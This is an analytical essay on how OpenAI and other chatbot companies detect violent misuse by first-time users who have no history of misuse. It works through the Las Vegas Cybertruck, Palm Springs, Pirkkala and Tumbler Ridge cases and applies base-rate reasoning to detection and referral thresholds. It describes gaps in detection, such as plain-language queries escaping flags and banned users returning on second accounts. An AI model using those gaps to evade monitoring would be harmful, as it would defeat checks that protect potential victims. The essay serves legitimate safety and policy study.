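# Detecting one-off misuse of AI models by novices without a pattern history

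## What a first-time misuser is and how AI companies look for misuse

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, monitor how people use them. Some users seek help with fraud, hacking, propaganda or violence, and the companies respond by refusing requests, closing accounts and occasionally telling the police. Much of this work depends on comparing new activity with a pattern history, meaning earlier behaviour, linked accounts or the known methods of a group. Investigators have no such history to use when someone misuses a model once, alone and for personal reasons.

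A first-time misuser is someone who uses an AI model toward serious harm and whose account and public record show no earlier misuse. Being a first-time misuser is easy to confuse with being a novice, who lacks the training or experience that the harmful task normally requires. It is also easy to confuse with having motives or methods that fit no known profile, such as that of a terrorist cell or a fraud ring.

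A person can have one of these properties without the others. A trained chemist with a spotless record who joined a known terrorist group would have only the clean record. Workers in South-East Asian scam centres may have little skill, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that they mostly used ChatGPT for simple jobs like translation, but they belong to a business that fraud investigators know well. Experienced people can also use unfamiliar methods. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a social media team, probably at a private Chinese technology company, that invented immigrant personas to urge a YouTuber to criticise the United States. OpenAI thought the tactic was new, but the team was of a familiar type and ran a cluster of accounts.

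The hardest person to detect probably has all three properties, although lack of skill can also make someone easier to detect. A novice does not use the tools and jargon that analysts recognise, but is likely to need more help from the model and to ask for it more plainly.

### The monitoring chain

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence, from the chatbot's first reply up to a report to the police. It gives no error rates. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the statement for mentioning no actual case; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised for one days earlier.

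Even a new account is seldom anonymous. According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects an account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, any payment information, IP address, device information and rough location, as well as everything the person types or uploads. It may also receive information from "trusted security and safety partners". OpenAI can therefore often tell who a new user is, but it has no past conduct to compare with the current conversation.

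The chain begins with the model's refusal. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to answer neutral questions about violence without operational detail. The model needs only the current conversation to do this, so it works the same way for newcomers as for everyone else. Since May 2026, the model can also have more context on returning users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things in a user's earlier conversations, which a specially trained model writes and OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In internal tests on hard cases of harm to others, the company's updates improved safe responses by 16% within one long conversation and by 52% across several conversations. These figures are not directly comparable because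 the tests differ and OpenAI did not give the starting levels. However, when a person has only one short conversation, the model has no earlier notes and few earlier messages to help it interpret a later request.

In October 2026 OpenAI added a measure between refusal and a ban. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several chats end this way. A first-time misuser could therefore have a chat ended without reaching the threshold for a pause.

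Automated detection runs during the conversation. OpenAI uses classifiers, which score a message or conversation for a kind of content or risk, along with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Blocklists and hash-matching find only what someone has already listed. If a newcomer writes in his own words, only the classifiers and reasoning models can flag the conversation, and whether a person sees it depends on their error rates. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised the Canadian government in a February 2026 letter that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds of its systems for detecting violence.

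Trained staff then review what the systems flag. They work under confidentiality rules with limited access to user data, and they consider the exchange itself, the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". A newcomer has no such patterns, so the reviewer has to judge intent from the text, which may be only a page long. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation of the rules or escalate the case for closer review.

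When staff find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, which may include closing the person's other accounts and blocking new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI may keep data from a banned account even after the user asks for its deletion, so a banned user has a pattern history if the company recognises them next time. But O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI's system for finding repeat violators had missed a second account belonging to the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, whose first account the company had banned in June 2025.

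Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, rating the overall risk by structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on the difficult ones. OpenAI has described these criteria only in outline. Investigators of an organised operation can follow links to other accounts, websites and security firms' published work, but for a newcomer acting alone they have only the account information, the conversation and whatever they can find in public sources.

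The last step is referral, a company's voluntary report of a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's referral threshold, the level of apparent risk at which it makes such a report, is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the company loosened its criteria before February 2026 to allow for users who pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. This matters for first-time misusers because a single conversation may well leave out at least one of the three.

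In a referral, the company identifies a user to the authorities without being asked, unlike when it answers a government request. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI gives user data to officials who ask for it only on valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In most of those cases, the authorities presumably already had someone in mind.

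The whole chain covers only models that a company runs itself. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that within a year malicious users would run models on their own machines, where AI companies couldn't see them. This has partly come true. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a Chinese influence effort that used locally deployed models. OpenAI learned of it because one participant also used ChatGPT to edit his status reports.

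### Why threat reports favour patterns

OpenAI has published reports on malicious users since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Nearly all the cases concern groups. OpenAI explained this focus by pointing to a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on who is asking and why. The company wrote that, to stop abuse without disrupting ordinary users, it concentrates on patterns of threat-actor behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

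One group of Chinese-language accounts from the October 2025 report shows how this helps. The users asked for polite emails to academics and help with fairly routine code, as many office workers do. But their activity overlapped with that of hackers whom two security firms had already described, and in at least one case the email address for a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which are emails meant to trick the recipient. Almost no innocent user would share that address, so the match let OpenAI act on requests that it could not fairly have punished on their own.

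Links between accounts can also lead investigators from one identified account to the rest of a cluster. In another case, a set of Korean-language accounts, many of them active in the same narrow time windows, worked on separate parts of what looked like one hacking effort. Investigators also recognised a Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 when it came back with websites posing as the same African and British news outlets. The June 2026 report continues this approach. Both of its operations are account clusters, which OpenAI characterised by their language, their use of software to hide their location, and the behaviour of related accounts on the social network X.

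This method misses the person with one account, no accomplices and no footprint elsewhere. If such a person asks gray-zone questions, investigators have no shared address or returning website to help them judge intent. The published cases also can't show how many such people there are, because OpenAI selected the cases by a method that rarely finds them. The reports do include individual users, such as several whom OpenAI banned over apparent ties to Chinese government entities, but in those cases the suspected affiliation served as the pattern.

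OpenAI does look at some single conversations. Its sentence about isolated interactions comes from a report on scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* covers both that sentence and the company's separate process for threats to others, in which signs of a plan to hurt someone can be enough to send a conversation to a human reviewer. That process can catch a first-time misuser who is planning violence, but only if the conversation is alarming enough on its own.

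### Base rates, errors and odds

Without a pattern to match, the company must use imperfect signs to pick a few dangerous people out of a very large population. Three quantities determine how well it can do this. The base rate, *b*, is the share of the population with the property the company is looking for, such as planning an attack. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of true cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless people or conversations that it flags.

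A reviewer who receives a flag wants to know something else: how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. In a population of *N* people there are *N* × *b* true cases, and the detector flags *s* × *N* × *b* of them. There are *N* × (1 − *b*) harmless people, and the detector flags *f* × *N* × (1 − *b*) of those. Dividing the true flags by all flags removes *N*:

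PPV = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator can easily be far larger than the first. For even half of the flags to be right, *f* × (1 − *b*) must be no larger than *s* × *b*, so the false-positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate, or smaller. Better sensitivity helps little, because *s* cannot exceed 1. A detector's false-positive rate may also look far lower per conversation than per person, because a harmless person who holds hundreds of conversations gives the detector hundreds of chances to flag him wrongly.

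The same reasoning has a second form, which suits the way evidence accumulates. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so the prior odds, before any sign appears, are *b* / (1 − *b*). The likelihood ratio of a sign is how many times more common the sign is among true cases than among everyone else. For a detector's flag it equals *s* / *f*. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

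An investigator with several signs can multiply by the ratio for each one, as long as each sign adds information that the others do not contain. Ten angry messages in one evening, for example, count as closer to one sign than to ten. A shared email address, as in the phishing case, has a very large ratio, but that kind of sign comes from a pattern history.

A clean account is weak evidence that a user is harmless. Almost all harmless users have one, so its likelihood ratio is close to the share of actual misusers who also have one, which cannot exceed 1. A clean account can therefore lower the odds of misuse but can hardly raise them. Reviewers who count it in a user's favour will be right on average but will misjudge first-time misusers.

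OpenAI has not published the figures needed for these formulas. It announced more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, or how many arrests or charges followed. Arrests would only roughly indicate the PPV, and calculating sensitivity would require a count of the dangerous users whom nobody flagged.

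### Making a threat and posing one

Practitioners of threat assessment, who judge whether a particular person is moving toward an attack, do not assume that an explicit threat is the sign with the highest likelihood ratio. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995), a guide for American police and security officers, separates making a threat, which people do for many reasons, including to vent, from posing one, which means being a real danger. Some people who make threats go on to pose them, many never do, and some who pose a threat never make one.

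People who make threats they don't mean produce false positives, which lower a detector's positive predictive value (PPV). Any detector that relies on threats will also miss people who intend harm but don't say so, which limits its sensitivity.

John Salvi, one of the guide's examples, belongs nearer to the quiet group. In April 1993 he told the leader of an anti-abortion protest in Massachusetts that the man who had recently killed a doctor in Florida was a hero. She was worried enough to alert a police officer that day, although by her account he threatened nobody. In December 1994 he opened fire at two clinics, killing two people and wounding five. His remark stands out because of the attack that followed. The guide does not say how many people made similar remarks and never attacked anyone, and a likelihood ratio for the remark can't be calculated without that number.

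Fein and colleagues advised investigators to look for behaviour connected with an attack: interest in possible targets, communication with or about them, thoughts of harming oneself or others, getting or practising with weapons, and following or approaching someone. They warned against expecting a fixed target. Arthur Bremer and John Hinckley, who both set out to kill a president, each considered several targets and changed their choice before attacking. A referral rule that required a named victim could have missed either man.

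To learn about such behaviour, the guide's investigators could interview the subject, talk to relatives and colleagues, search police and health records, and read what the subject had written. Of these sources, a chatbot company has only the writing. The user may write with unusual candour while he is still making up his mind, but the company cannot tell whether he has bought a gun or followed anyone home unless he mentions it.

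## The Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion of January 2025

At about 8:40 on the morning of 1 January 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel exploded at the entrance of the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the explosion and was the only person who died. Police at first counted seven injured bystanders, but their final report, which the document archive The Black Vault summarised in November 2025, gives six. The Gazette's *Green Beret who died in Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion used generative AI* (2025) reported that the damage could have been much greater because much of the explosive material never went off.

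Six days after the explosion, the Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT in his planning. McMahill knew of no earlier case in the United States of someone using it to help build a device.

### A soldier with a clean record

Livelsberger was 37, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, on approved leave from a posting in Germany. He had a Bronze Star for valour and no criminal history, and McMahill said neither the FBI nor his own department had known of him as a danger. Some people did know he was struggling. According to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025), he had received mental health help over the previous year, and officials had judged him stable enough to go home for Christmas. He had left the family house around Christmas after a dispute with his wife over alleged infidelity. She told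 officials she did not believe he would want to hurt anyone.

His motives were mixed. The FBI thought he probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, and his notes describe memories of Afghanistan that had ruined his relationships. They also denounce the country's leaders and call the explosion a "wake-up call". He wrote that he meant to kill only himself, although investigators found things in the truck that suggested otherwise. According to Fox News, the final police report treated the attack as planned rather than impulsive but did not call it terrorism.

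Whether he was a novice depends on the part of the task. He was no novice with explosives. He had spent 19 years in the Army, and although he never formally held an explosives post, his Special Forces training would have covered the subject. Some fellow soldiers thought that a man with his background could have built something far more destructive. But much of what he asked ChatGPT concerned shops, consumer products and state laws, which an Army career does not teach, and he got at least one purchase wrong. Scripps News' *Investigators* reported that the exploding targets he bought, a product for sport shooters, were not the type he believed he was buying.

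He fits the description of a first-time misuser much better. His public record was clean, and the published accounts describe no earlier misuse of his ChatGPT account. His questions didn't reveal his training, so a reviewer who saw only the text would probably have taken him for a beginner.

### One hour on 27 December

Livelsberger questioned ChatGPT on 27 December 2024, the day before he picked up the truck in Denver, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reported more than 17 prompts within one hour. The Review-Journal later put the number at 22. He wrote in plain English and used none of the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals.

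The police showed the questions in groups on slides, so their exact order is uncertain. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprinted New York Times article, first lists questions about how much of an explosive product he could legally buy and what kind of gun would set it off. Next come questions about where he could find supplies on his route from Colorado to Nevada, and last, about phones that need no personal information to activate. Other accounts add questions about how much explosive he would need and how fireworks compare with stronger materials. Scripps News reports that he asked how to buy a gun, rather than a phone, without identifying himself. The phone is more likely, because CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* also mentions it and The Star quotes the question itself.

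He acted on the answers, or at least around the time he received them. According to a journal on his phone, he bought two guns on the day of the chats, the exploding targets on 28 December and what police believed was the fuel on 29 December.

OpenAI found the conversation only after the police had named the driver, when an investigator at the company checked whether he had used ChatGPT. OpenAI then gave the logs to the police. The company said that ChatGPT had "provided warnings against harmful or illegal activities". If so, something in his questions was enough to change the replies, but no published account mentions an alert before the investigator's search, and Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear whether any safeguard had been triggered.

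At the time, OpenAI may have had few means of doing so. Tim Marple, a former member of its investigations team, told the New York Times that while he was there the team mainly reported child-exploitation material, as federal law requires. After the explosion, OpenAI created AutoInvestigator, a channel on its internal messaging platform that shows staff worrying activity by users. An automated system sends an alert when a user's activity seems to be becoming more frightening.

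McMahill said he did not think the questions could have raised any flags. According to Scripps News, he had been asked whether a government agency could have spotted them, and he did not believe that such a capability existed. His answer therefore does not establish whether OpenAI, which had the text as soon as Livelsberger typed it, could have flagged the questions.

For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT within two weeks of the attack. It answered 21 in detail and refused one, about making sure that the explosives went off. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) also found that the questions still got answers. These trials make it likely that Livelsberger met little resistance, but they cannot show exactly what he received, since a chatbot's answers vary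 and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

It is less clear whether the answers helped him. Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren treated the information about firearms as important to the plan. But federal investigators could not determine what had started the explosion, and the fuel ignited first. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, thought Livelsberger could have found everything in the exchange elsewhere. David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University said the answers saved Livelsberger time, because with a search engine he would have had to pick the facts out of a list of documents.

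### Ordinary questions in combination

Nobody has published how often ChatGPT's users ask about these subjects, so the likelihood ratio of each question has to be judged without data. It is probably low for the questions about legal limits, because shops sell exploding targets to sport shooters, and a person who asks what the law allows usually wants to stay within it. Questions about fireworks must be especially common four days before New Year's Eve. Hunters, collectors and people moving house all want to know where to find a gun shop. Ordinary buyers of exploding targets also have to ask which gun would set them off, because the targets are made to be shot at, although the question looks damning on a police slide.

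Fewer people ask how fireworks compare with high explosives or how much material an explosion would take, though students and novelists sometimes do. People also ask the question about the phone for innocent reasons, including journalists, people hiding from a violent partner and people who dislike giving their details to phone companies.

The questions are harder to explain together, because most innocent explanations cover only some of them. A sport shooter has no obvious need for an anonymous phone, and someone hiding from a violent partner has no obvious need to compare fireworks with high explosives. A system that scored each message separately would have missed this, but one that read the whole hour of messages could have caught it.

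The combination of questions is stronger evidence of planning when harmless people rarely ask them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten million is planning an attack, and that each of five kinds of question is 20 times more common among planners than among everyone else. If the five were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 20⁵, or 3.2 million. The odds that the user was a planner would then be 0.32, or about a one in four chance. But a sport shooter preparing for a New Year's trip might well ask the first four together. If that set of four is only 200 times more common among planners, the fifth question, about the phone, raises the ratio to 4,000, and the odds are 1 in 2,500.

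Even the lower figure could justify a closer look. A company might reasonably pay staff to read 2,500 conversations to find one planner, but giving the police 2,500 names for the same purpose would be very hard to defend. The Star put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million weekly users in early 2026. If one in a million of them asked a similar set of questions in a given week, OpenAI would have 800 people to consider, and another group the week after.

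Marple said that a real threat is in some ways easier to judge in a chatbot conversation than in a search query, because the conversation contains much more. Livelsberger's published questions had little of this advantage. They were short and factual, much like searches, and gave no reasons or feelings. Marple also named some likely false positives: people writing fiction or engaging in fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to see how chatbots respond. The Review-Journal's reporter, who retyped the 22 questions, was another. A system that read only the user's words could not have distinguished the reporter's harmless conversation from Livelsberger's.

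Clearer context would help only if the systems used it. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* described tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Researchers posed as users interested in violence and planted clues such as racist remarks. Eight of the ten chatbots still helped in more than half of their responses. The tests measured only the replies, and a company might still flag a conversation that its chatbot had answered.

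### What a reviewer could have known

Livelsberger's questions to ChatGPT look more suspicious in hindsight. The police selected them because they were relevant to the attack, and presented them to people who already knew about the explosion. A reviewer on 27 December would have seen them mixed in with whatever else he was asking ChatGPT at the time, and with the conversations of every other user the system had flagged.

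Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that judging a threat means finding out where the user lives, what he has posted before and whether he seems to have the means to carry it out. Here, that search might have turned up a decorated soldier with no criminal record. A reviewer could have found this reassuring, since soldiers often shoot for sport, or worrying, since a Special Forces sergeant has the means to do serious harm.

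Even by reading the chat log carefully, the reviewer could not have known to warn the hotel, because Livelsberger had apparently not yet settled on it as his target. In a note of 31 December, four days after the chats, he was still heading for the glass walkway at the Grand Canyon, where he would make a last decision "for the final commit or not". McMahill said investigators did not know why he had gone to Las Vegas instead.

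The published questions were also only about means, with no mention of wanting to hurt anyone. A reviewer had good reason to look at the rest of the account and perhaps suspend it, but even OpenAI's current, looser criteria for referral would hardly have justified calling the police.

Other people knew the more telling facts. The Army knew about his counselling, and his wife knew that he had left home. In December he sent a former girlfriend videos of the truck with its headlights flashing to music. He also emailed a retired Army intelligence officer that he had a vehicle bomb with him, but described a plan to escape to Mexico and asked the man to hold the message until after 1 January. That email comes closer to leakage, an attacker's disclosure of his intent to someone else, than anything in the published questions. Federal officials told ABC News that the FBI received it only after the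 attack.

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that lists of guns able to ignite explosives were "straightforwardly" the kind of thing a model should refuse to give. This criticism of OpenAI does not rely on hindsight, because a model can refuse such a request without assessing the user or knowing what will happen. After a refusal, a sport shooter would have needed a few minutes to find the answer in the product's instructions. Livelsberger might have needed little longer, so the case for refusing is stronger than the case that a refusal would have stopped him.

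### Two attacks in May 2025

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. He too had consulted a chatbot about explosives. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* dates the chatbot records to 22 January, nearly four months before the bombing. Officials did not name the program, according to CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025).

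That was a much longer warning than five days, and Bartkus had left other evidence. ABC News reported on social media accounts, believed to be his, with archived videos of homemade explosive devices going back at least six years. Prosecutors also alleged that he had an accomplice, Daniel Park, who shared his belief that people should not be born without their consent and sent him large amounts of explosive ingredients. The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reported that the alleged plotting lasted more than a year. If the accounts were his, Bartkus had a pattern history, but mostly outside the chatbot. To detect it, the chatbot's company would have had to link its user to a video channel or a series of deliveries, both of which were easier for other people to see.

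In the same month, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three female classmates at school. He had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to Security Management, citing an analysis by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research group. This second-hand account does not identify the chatbot, so it is impossible to say what its operator could have noticed.

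Even so, the case shows how a person unknown to the police can create a pattern history without doing anything in public. On the first evening, such a user is as new to the company as Livelsberger was. After several months of drafts on one account, the company has a record of misuse that outsiders lack. It can compare each conversation with earlier ones, notice that a grievance has turned into a plan, and judge him on far more than a page of text. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced a year after the Pirkkala attack, are well suited to this kind of user.

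## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: flagged, banned and not reported

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account and its staff had reviewed the activity. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Automated detection worked in this case, at least the first time, whereas nobody has established whether the company behind the Pirkkala attacker's chatbot ever noticed him. The difficulty for OpenAI was deciding what Van Rootselaar's conversations meant and what to do about them.

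### From the first flag to the apology

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had written about scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) described the activity as extensive. O'Leary later explained that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to make a referral. According to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Some wanted to, but company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold. OpenAI banned the account that month. Van Rootselaar later used a second account, which OpenAI did not connect to her until after the attack.

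On 10 February she took two guns from her home and killed her mother and 11-year-old brother, The New York Times (2026) reported. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, wounded two other students and killed herself.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found her second account and gave that to the police as well.

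The ban became public about ten days after the attack. On 24 February federal ministers met OpenAI representatives, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not do so quickly. O'Leary's letter to the minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, followed on 26 February. In April a local newspaper published a letter from Altman, who wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia premier David Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

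### Why the account fell below the threshold

Before the shooting, OpenAI had published only a short version of its rule for referring users to the police. The company might do so if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to a blog post quoted in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. After the shooting, OpenAI described the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk" of such harm. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

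A person can be dangerous before making any plan, and a reviewer who must find evidence of planning in the text will pass over someone who is still fantasising. OpenAI has described its old criteria only in outline, but O'Leary's account of how the company relaxed them suggests that reviewers had been looking for a target, a means and a time.

Van Rootselaar may have supplied part of this. In September 2026 Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had closed her first account because she sought advice on mass-killing scenarios set in a famous real shopping mall, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026). If so, the reviewers knew of a place, though not the one she later attacked, and a kind of weapon. They apparently had no date and no clear sign that she meant to act.

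The reviewers were probably right that the danger was not imminent. The attack was eight months away, and nothing published so far suggests that she had decided on it by June. Requiring imminence makes sense for a threat to kill someone tonight, when the police must go at once, but it works badly for early warnings, because the more time there is to help or stop a person, the less imminent the danger looks.

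A first-time planner may also have no reason to type the three things. People mostly ask a chatbot about what they don't know, and attackers choose the date themselves. Someone who lives in a house with guns doesn't need to ask where to get one. The target may change, as it did for Bremer and Hinckley, or may still be undecided, as it apparently was when Livelsberger asked his questions. A lone attacker also has no one to tell about the plan, whereas members of a group have to tell one another where and when to meet, so investigators who can read their messages may find a place and a time.

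Requiring all three elements can therefore exclude many true cases even if each element is fairly common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people planning an attack mention a target to a chatbot, half mention a means and a fifth mention a date. If the three were independent, only 5% of planners would mention all of them (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). A rule requiring at least two would include 35% of planners, but it would also include more harmless people. A crime novelist usually has a victim and a weapon in mind, and often a date too, so even a conversation with all three elements may be innocent.

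### OpenAI's reasons for caution

O'Leary presented referrals as a conflict between public safety and the privacy of users, the vast majority of whom use ChatGPT responsibly. OpenAI gave the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, a more specific reason. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the company worried that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers turned up unannounced. Edelson, a law firm that was seeking clients among the affected families, cited the remark to criticise OpenAI.

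It is still reasonable to worry about a loose rule for reporting users to the police. Teenagers write a lot of dark material, and most of those reported would be harmless. Some would be unwell, and a visit from armed officers could make things worse. Van Rootselaar was 17 or 18 when OpenAI reviewed her account.

However, the argument applies more to unannounced visits than to referrals. Police who receive a name can check their own records, telephone a parent, ask a mental health worker to call, or do nothing. A company that withholds the name to spare a teenager a visit also rules out these gentler responses. Officers had already been to the home several times, so one more visit might have added little distress, but OpenAI had no way of knowing about the earlier visits.

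The reported debate is useful evidence because it took place before the attack. Nearly everyone who has judged Livelsberger's questions already knew about the explosion, while the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 had only Van Rootselaar's account to judge from. However, the published reports do not show how many other users the same employees wanted to report who never hurt anyone. If they often made such recommendations, being right about Van Rootselaar is weak evidence of good judgement.

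### Whether the new rule would have worked in advance

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria, and that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to qualify for referral. The company promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, so that referrals would reach the right people quickly, and to get better at detecting users who return after a ban. O'Leary added that under the new criteria OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it found the account today.

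In April 2026 OpenAI still gave its threshold as an imminent and credible risk. That is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's statement about an account whose owner attacked eight months later. Perhaps reviewers saw something more alarming in the account than anyone has made public. If not, OpenAI must now read "imminent" loosely enough to cover a danger with no date. The word would then no longer limit referrals much, and a great many other users might qualify.

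Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not design the new rule around Van Rootselaar. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the shooting. She did not give a date for the looser criteria.

Her statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is much weaker evidence that the rule works. OpenAI made the statement under pressure from ministers, about a single account, when everyone knew what its owner had done. Many bad rules would also have led OpenAI to refer this account. For example, if OpenAI reported everyone who describes a shooting, it would have reported Van Rootselaar, but also thousands of novelists and video game players.

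A better test would use all the accounts that OpenAI banned for violent content in June 2025. Reviewers who did not know what the owners later did would apply the new criteria to each account. Suppose there were 1,000 accounts and the reviewers chose to refer 300, including Van Rootselaar's. The police would have had 299 other people to look into, spread over many countries, which might be acceptable. With 100,000 accounts, the same proportion would produce 30,000 referrals, and the police could easily miss hers. For comparison, OpenAI announced more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

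OpenAI has agreed to something like the first half of this test. Diab reports in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that Altman assured Solomon in early March 2026 that the company would review past cases under its new procedures to see whether it should report any. Reviewers would not know how most of those cases would turn out, so the number they chose to report would be a fairer measure of the rule than the shooter's account alone.

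Looser reporting criteria affect old cases only if someone reopens them. If OpenAI's were in force before February, it could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned. By O'Leary's reasoning, the police would then have received Van Rootselaar's name before the attack.

### What OpenAI could see and what the police knew

Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, pointed out that the police already knew Van Rootselaar well. Officers had gone to her home on several mental health calls, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. They had also seized firearms from the household, and the lawful owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, petitioned for their return. CP24 also reported that the authorities had apprehended her more than once under the Mental Health Act. The police therefore knew that there had been guns in a home with a person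 in repeated crisis, though the two guns she took from home may not have been among those they had seized.

OpenAI knew none of this unless she mentioned it, but it could see her violent scenarios, which the police apparently could not. Mark Follman, who wrote the September article in Mother Jones, was interviewed for *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). He said that her two accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and graphic images of violence and self-harm. He did not say how much of this was in the first account, the only one the reviewers had in June.

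Diab used the contrast to argue against a legal duty to report, the subject of the dispute over Canada's Bill C-34. He wrote that professionals assess a threat from a person's intent, capability and inclination, and that a company with only "fragments of language" lacks most of what they need. He is right about what OpenAI lacked, but the police lacked what OpenAI had, so the same facts can support a referral. Most mental health calls have nothing to do with mass murder, and most violent stories come from people whose homes the police have never visited. Seeing both kinds of evidence about the same person is more worrying than seeing either alone. The two are not fully independent, since a person in crisis may be more likely both to write violent fantasies and to need the police, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the danger.

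Only OpenAI could have connected the account to the police records. The police didn't know the account existed, so they had no reason to ask about it, but an officer given the user's name could have searched the records, probably in minutes. Such a search takes much less work than a visit and need not alarm anyone, although it does mean showing the police a user's private conversation.

For many first-time misusers, a search of police files would turn up nothing. If OpenAI had reported Livelsberger, the police would have found a soldier with no criminal record. They would have known little more than the company did, and would have had to either send someone to talk to him or let the matter drop. Referral was unusually likely to help in Van Rootselaar's case because the police already had the information that OpenAI lacked.

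Even so, nobody knows whether a referral would have saved the victims. The police and hospitals had already used some of their strongest powers, and the attack still happened. Diab suggested that the main failure may have been in mental health care and crisis response, rather than in AI regulation. A referral in June would have given the authorities eight months and a reason to look again at the guns, which is a good argument for making one.

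### What a ban does to visibility

Closing an account stops the user from getting more help through it, but also stops the company from monitoring the user there. After June 2025, OpenAI could no longer tell from the first account whether Van Rootselaar had lost interest in violence or was turning her fantasies into a plan.

OpenAI seems to have treated a ban as the response to a lower level of risk than one that calls for the police. That makes sense for enforcing a product's rules. For keeping track of a dangerous person, though, a ban without a referral may be the worst combination, because it leaves nobody monitoring them. Leaving the account open would have let OpenAI see what the user did next, but it would have risked giving a potential killer further help and required the company to keep monitoring someone it already considered unacceptable as a customer. If OpenAI had banned the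 user and also made a referral, the police could have taken over when the company stopped monitoring.

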